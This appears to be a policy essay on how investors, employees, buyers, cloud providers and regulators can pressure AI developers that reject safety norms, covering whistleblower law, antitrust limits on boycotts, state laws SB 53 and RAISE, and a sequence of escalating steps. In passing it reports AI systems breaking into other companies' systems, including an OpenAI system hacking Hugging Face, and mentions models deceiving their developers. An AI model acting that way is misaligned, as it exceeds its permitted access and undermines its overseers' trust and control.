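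Developers pay much of their staff's salary in shares earned over several years. An engineer who resigns with $2 million of shares still unearned loses them. Kim is seeking the return of shares he says he forfeited, according to Leodex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination*. Once employees own their shares, however, they can afford to leave, as those who started companies after the SpaceX merger did.

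OpenAI used employees' shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the terms within about a week. One employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. His case shows how much money a company can make employees risk by speaking up, and that it may back down quickly when the public finds out.

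California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so rivals can easily hire from each other. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly stealing its trade secrets through an engineer OpenAI had hired, but a federal judge dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). The dismissal should reassure employees who take only their skills to a new employer.

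### Whistleblowers in California

California has long forbidden employers to punish workers for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, whether to the government or to a manager. This leaves a gap for voluntary norms, because an engineer who complains that the company skipped a test it had promised may not be reporting anything illegal. In the lawsuit, Kim tries to get around this gap by arguing that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to helping spread weapons of mass destruction.

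California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly closed the gap on 1 January 2026. It protects certain employees who report activities they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

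The new protection came too late for Kim, who lost his job in September 2025. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a danger may not qualify. Musk has written that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). A lawyer for an xAI engineer could quote this to argue that the law covers all of xAI's staff, though a court might well disagree.

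Since its listing, SpaceX has also been subject to federal laws that protect employees of public companies who report securities fraud. If SpaceX told investors it had tested Grok in a certain way, and an engineer knew it hadn't, the engineer could report that to the SEC. The engineer might receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceeded $1 million. A precise safety claim in a company's filings therefore helps employees as well as shareholders.

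Speaking up is risky even with legal protection. A lawsuit can take years, and other companies may avoid hiring someone who sued their last employer. Kim did find work, as president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, but most engineers can't expect a similar offer. Colleagues, campaigners or a rival company could make speaking up easier by promising employees legal fees and a job before they come forward.

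### Signs that the pressure is working

A change in how the company tests or releases models is better evidence that a protest worked than the size of the protest.

| Pressure | Good sign | Sign that proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder votes | The company adopts the practice, perhaps in return for the withdrawal of a proposal | Strong outside support and no response |
| New investment or loans | The contract makes money depend on an outside test | Investors publish a letter of concern |
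| Securities suits | A settlement changes how the company tests models | The company pays and admits nothing |
| Resignations | The company delays a release, or gives the next head of safety the power to stop one | Somebody new gets the same title |
| Internal complaints | Managers fix the problem and the person who raised it keeps their job | The company has a hotline |

Some pressure from investors and employees will stay private. A large shareholder may change a chief executive's mind over dinner, or an engineer may stop a bad release by threatening to quit. Outsiders can still check how long a company's heads of safety stay and what they say when they leave.

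## Acting together, and turning the norm into law

A buyer, cloud company or insurer that refuses to deal with a holdout usually achieves little alone, because the holdout finds a substitute. If every supplier refused at once, the holdout would have no substitute.

Suppose a holdout sells its model through five cloud companies, each worth $60 million a year to it. The figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. As more of these companies stop selling the model, the remaining ones can recover less of the lost business.

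| Clouds that refuse | Sales affected, $ million | Share replaced (s) | Net loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.8 | 24 |
| 3 | 180 | 0.6 | 72 |
| 4 | 240 | 0.3 | 168 |
| 5 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

In the earlier examples, an outside test cost $40 million and holding back a model for a month cost almost $120 million. Three cloud providers together could therefore force the test, and four could force the delay.

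In practice nobody knows which cloud providers will refuse. If each of the five has a 50% chance of refusing and decides independently, the holdout's expected loss is about $67 million. If they decide together, with the same 50% chance that all refuse and otherwise none does, the expected loss rises to $150 million, which is enough to outweigh the month's delay. An agreement among the providers would produce this effect most reliably, but American law makes such agreements risky.

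### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to deal with a particular company can be an illegal boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts almost automatically, especially when powerful competitors cut a rival off from something it needs, and judge others by their effect on competition. A private plaintiff that wins collects three times its losses plus legal fees.

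A concern for safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. Cloud companies that agreed to drop Grok to protect the public could expect a similar ruling. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell or have invested in models that compete with Grok, so an agreement among them would look like rivals removing a competitor.

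Customers are in a better position when they act together, but they can still lose a great deal. In 2019 members of the World Federation of Advertisers, including Mars, Unilever and Procter & Gamble, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to keep their adverts away from harmful content. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several of its members, alleging that a boycott had cost it billions of dollars. Two days later GARM halted its activities because it could not afford to fight the suit, as Webster (2024) reported.

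On 26 March 2026 a federal judge in Dallas dismissed X's case against the advertisers, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). The judge wrote that X "has not stated an antitrust injury", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. The only harm X had described was that its customers "collectively chose X's competitors over X", according to Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods.

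X appealed, and in July 2026 the two sides settled. Although X had lost the ruling, the federation agreed not to revive GARM or set up anything like it, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). The ruling offers limited reassurance to anyone planning a similar group for AI, because it came from one trial judge and the settlement ended the appeal.

Insurers abandoned their climate alliance even though no court had ruled against it. Eight large insurers and reinsurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021, promising to cut the emissions linked to the businesses they insured. Munich Re left in March 2023, saying it could pursue its climate goals better alone than in a group that exposed it to antitrust risk. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members to question whether the alliance was legal. By the end of that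 month, six of the eight founders had left, and the alliance closed in 2024. American insurers have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law where states regulate them, but it does not cover boycotts. Jointly refusing to insure an AI company that rejects the norms would therefore be one of the riskier steps insurers could take.

AI developers now face a similar suit over their own restraint. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI then joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. By 21 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI faced an antitrust suit alleging that they coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*,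 2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, since a company may slow down because it finds a rival's public argument convincing. But the suit gives every developer's lawyers a reason to advise against even discussing a joint pause.

### When officials apply the pressure

Officials can bring about a joint refusal without any agreement between companies by pressuring each company separately. The First Amendment restricts such pressure if the officials aim to punish speech.

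The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024. In 2018 Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and banks. According to the National Rifle Association, she told executives at Lloyd's that the department would be less interested in pursuing certain insurance violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also issued guidance urging insurers and banks to consider whether dealing with the NRA could harm their reputations.

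The Court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their power over a private company to make it punish the group for its views. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the wording of the request, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the request as a threat and whether the official mentioned consequences. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was personally immune from the NRA's claim for damages, but that ruling did not change the constitutional rule.

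The rule would cover some kinds of pressure on an AI developer but probably not others. If a state official threatened to investigate insurers unless they dropped xAI over Grok's political answers, the case would closely resemble *Vullo*. An official who told insurers to ask every developer whether outsiders had tested its model for help with nerve agents would face much less legal risk, because that question doesn't concern anyone's opinions. Demands about "misinformation" or hateful content fall between the two, and an official would be unwise to back them with a threat.

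Courts also have not settled whether a model's output is speech at all. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's answers were protected speech. Even if the output is not speech, a developer could argue that its own decisions about how the model should answer are.

A holdout must also show that the official's pressure caused its loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who blamed federal officials for social networks' decisions to remove posts. The plaintiffs had not adequately linked the removals to the officials, partly because the networks had moderated similar posts before the officials contacted them. A cloud company that adopts and publishes its testing standard before any official contacts it could show that the decision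 was its own.

### What companies can still do together

Several kinds of collective pressure remain lawful, or at least carry much less risk:

- **Separate decisions.** A company can generally choose whom it deals with. If several refuse the same developer, their similar behaviour is not enough to prove a conspiracy, although emails between them about the decision might be.
- **A shared public standard.** An independent body could publish a test, and each cloud company, buyer and insurer could decide for itself whether to require it. They should not discuss which developers to exclude.
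- **Certification open to everyone.** Any developer should be able to apply, see the criteria and appeal, and its rivals should not control the vote. In the 1980s, steel companies packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic electrical conduit out of a model building code. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the company sued over it immunity from antitrust law.
- **Government purchasing.** An agency can decide what it needs and make a test a condition of the contract, provided it isn't using the contract to punish a company's opinions.
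- **Consumer boycotts.** Ordinary people and campaign groups can organise a political boycott, which the Supreme Court protected in a 1982 case about a civil rights boycott in Mississippi.
- **Asking for a law.** Competitors may lobby together for legislation, even if it would hurt a rival that opposes it.

A shared standard could close part of the gap between $67 million and $150 million in the example. If all five cloud providers rely on the same certificate, a developer that fails to get it may lose several of them at once, even without any agreement among them. The effect would be weaker than a boycott's because each provider could still make an exception for a profitable customer.

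The government can also give companies some protection from antitrust liability. The Justice Department will review a proposed joint plan and state whether it intends to challenge it. The Defense Production Act goes further, giving companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements made under government supervision for national defence. Either procedure would suit a joint testing programme better than an attempt to drive one developer out of business.

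### What the law requires of a developer that signed nothing

Some of the voluntary norms have already become law, and these laws apply whether or not a developer has agreed to the voluntary norms. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law.

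The detailed duties in California and New York apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's strictest duties start at about a tenth of that computing. The California entries come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law, and the New York entries come from the text published by the New York State Senate.

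| Practice | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | The same, but "in detail" | Assess and reduce systemic risks; the Code offers one way to show this |
| Testing | Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new model | The same | Test the model, including by attacking it |
| Outside testers | Describe the approach to using them; disclose how far they were involved | The same | The Commission can test the model itself |
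| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Report without undue delay |
| Stopping a release | No power in the Act | No developing or operating a model in the state without a filed disclosure statement | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

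Large developers must therefore now publish a framework. In California, a company that fails to follow its own framework also breaks the law, so the attorney general can enforce what was once only a public promise. But both states leave most of the content to the company. A developer can set a weak threshold, or write that it "may" use outside testers, and still comply if it does what it wrote. If it later weakens the framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. xAI's framework, which includes a dishonesty threshold that critics consider irrelevant to catastrophic risk, could well satisfy the law without being useful.

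The incident-reporting rules also have gaps. In both states, developers generally have to report losing control of a model only if it causes death or injury. They must also report models that deceive them in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the summer's break-ins to other companies' systems might fall outside both definitions, depending on what the models did.

New York adds one requirement that outsiders can easily check. Large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator will publish a list of those that have filed. It could also close some of the gaps in reporting by writing further rules, without new legislation. It sits in the Department of Financial Services, which Vullo used to run, so its officials should already know the limits on pressure.

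The EU's law applies to American companies only if they offer their models in Europe. Meta refused the Code but must still meet the Act's requirements. A developer could instead keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with one in 2024, but it would lose sales there.

### Fines and enforcement

The state fines are small compared with what a large developer earns. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a developer with revenue of $14 billion a year takes in every 38 minutes. It would take 40 such fines to match the cost of the $40 million outside test. New York originally planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million but cut them by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's penalty for failing to file the disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any fees owed.

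A European fine could be much larger, up to 3% of revenue, which is $420 million for the same developer. If the developer expected the maximum fine, the $40 million test would be worthwhile when the chance of being fined was above about 10%, and the month's delay when it was above about 29%. These thresholds may be too low, since regulators rarely impose the maximum for a first offence.

Proof of a breach can matter more than the fine. If California proves that a developer lied about its tests, a government buyer or insurer has a much stronger reason to act than if the developer had only declined to sign a voluntary commitment. Shareholders could use the finding too. Producing such findings is probably the best use of a law with small penalties, but it depends on somebody investigating.

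In August 2026, California's attorney general announced a formal investigation into the incident in which OpenAI's system hacked Hugging Face. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September and says it is also monitoring the rest of the industry (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI had accepted all four of the main voluntary promises and disclosed the incident itself, so the investigation is weak evidence of how the state will treat a developer that discloses less. Only the attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53, and an attorney general has many other duties. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

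Others have asked for stronger remedies. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, according to Lau and colleagues. In November, advocacy groups sued several AI companies to make them freeze their models (AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026)). Such an order would burden a developer far more than a fine would, and the suits against Clearview AI likewise achieved most when they sought limits on its conduct. But it will be hard for the plaintiffs to persuade a judge to halt a whole technology before the harm they fear has happened.

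### Washington and the state laws

Congress can override state AI laws (pre-emption), and SB 53 provides that it will yield if this happens, but Congress has not yet done so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order, signed by Trump in December 2025, that told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president acting alone can't cancel a state law with an order like this, but Congress sometimes gives an agency the power to make rules that override state law. The privacy group EPIC's argument that no president or agency can cancel a state law, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), is therefore too strong about agencies. A developer should assume that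 the state laws apply until a court or Congress decides otherwise.

The federal proposals mostly offer a trade in which developers accept national duties and states lose some of their powers. A bipartisan draft from two House members would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Senate negotiators went further in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would create a legal duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The power to block a model would matter far more to a holdout than anything in SB 53.

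Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had stalled by 29 September and that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election. That month Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills. Senator Mark Warner promised to keep pushing one of them (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate's usual shortcut for passing a bill quickly requires every senator's consent, so a single objection can block it, and the failed attempts don't show how a majority would have voted.

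Democrats won the midterm elections and will control both chambers from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) says that state rules will probably continue to differ, but that a federal standard is now possible. Trump could still veto it. Supporters of a federal bill will have to decide how much state law to give up for it. A weak national standard that overrode New York's and California's laws could leave a holdout with fewer duties than it has today.

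### Whether to legislate now

Early rules may require the wrong tests. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous, and if Congress had written a test into law in 2024, it would probably look dated by now. A law can also favour large companies that already employ lawyers and testers, and it can delay valuable medical or scientific work.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, treats the first problem as a dilemma. Acting too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to avoid both by letting companies choose their methods and requiring them to disclose the results, which lawmakers can use to improve later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, takes a similar view, calling compulsory transparency the right place to start with a technology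 that changes so quickly.

This addresses the worry about wrong tests but allows weak ones, since a company that rejects the norms can choose an easy test and publish an excellent score. Lawmakers could ask for somewhat more without fixing today's test methods in law. For example, they could require an outside tester to choose the methods and publish an opinion on whether the company's own tests were adequate.

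The objection about incumbents is less convincing against the state laws, because their main duties don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million. An analysis by the California Assembly lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, which fits the suspicion that large developers want regulation, but it also lists several technology trade groups as opponents. Those groups probably wouldn't have opposed a bill that obviously benefited the big technology companies they represent.

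Neither state makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model, and the developer can publish its safety report the same day. A federal power to block releases could cause delays, so its supporters should set a deadline for each review and say what happens if the government misses it.

The best argument for legislating soon is that voluntary norms put the companies that follow them at a financial disadvantage. Suppose a careful developer pays $40 million for an outside test and loses $120 million by delaying a model for a month to fix the problems the test found. A holdout selling a similar model saves $160 million and may win some of the careful developer's customers. Requiring both companies by law to run the same test removes that advantage, at least among companies the law can reach.

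Legal pressure also affects whether companies keep voluntary promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under a programme that rewarded companies for finding and reporting their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep that promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were the least reliable.

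Self-regulation works better under a regulator's oversight, but a company threatened into signing a commitment may barely change its conduct. The comparison with pollution isn't perfect, because inspectors can measure factory emissions more easily than a model's dangers. It still suggests that a government should inspect a holdout more often after pressuring it into a promise. It also counts against relying on the September accord to reform a company with a bad record.

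### An order of action

Holdouts like Meta and xAI, which own their data centres and have founders who control the votes, are the hardest to influence. Refusing to rent them computers will do little, and other shareholders can't outvote the founders. The remaining steps are best taken roughly from least to most burdensome, each triggered by a clear event. The waiting periods are matters of judgement.

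| Step | What should trigger it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask | The developer refuses a named practice or misses a deadline it accepted | Write to the founder, offer to fix the stated objection and ask for a date |
| 2. Enforce existing law | A required document is missing or false, or the developer breaks its own framework | Report it to California's attorney general and, from January, New York's regulator |
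| 3. Put conditions on sales | 30 days pass without a date, and a new model or contract renewal is coming | Buyers, clouds, app stores and customers' insurers each decide whether to require a published outside test |
| 4. Organise key staff | The developer plans a release after skipping or failing a test for catastrophic risks | Researchers make one joint demand, with lawyers and job offers already arranged |
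| 5. Seek a court order | There is evidence of a specific danger, such as a failed test or an insider's report | A state attorney general asks a court to restrict the model |

Asking first takes little effort, and the Trump administration's emails to Meta about testing at least led the company to say publicly that it hoped to sign. Enforcement comes early because it doesn't depend on other companies being brave enough to act, and a proven breach makes the third step easier to defend. Enforcement can also start before the founder answers.

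Conditions on sales work best just before a release or renewal. An outside test is a bigger burden on a developer than the change to one feature that Apple demanded over Grok's images, so a buyer should also offer a reward. A federal agency could have a paid contract ready to sign on the day the test results arrive, which would be a firmer commitment than the loose purchasing promises Smith & Wesson received.

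Staff should make their demand before a release, after checking which disclosures California's whistleblower rules protect. A court order comes last because it needs the most evidence. But if a test shows that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon and the developer plans to release it next week, the person holding the evidence should go straight to the authorities instead of spending 30 days writing letters.

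The accord's deadlines for xAI are 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. New York's law takes effect between them, and the government's agreement for Grok expires in March. At each date, an outsider can check whether xAI has named an auditor, filed its disclosure statement and published a test run by someone it doesn't control.

Legislation takes the longest, so work on it should start now and run alongside all five steps. The most useful bill would require outside tests of the most capable models and give one named agency the power to temporarily block a release, with a quick appeal to a court. A second refusal by the same developer, or a breach that existing law doesn't cover, would be a good moment to press for a vote. A bill drafted now would also be ready if a serious accident came first.
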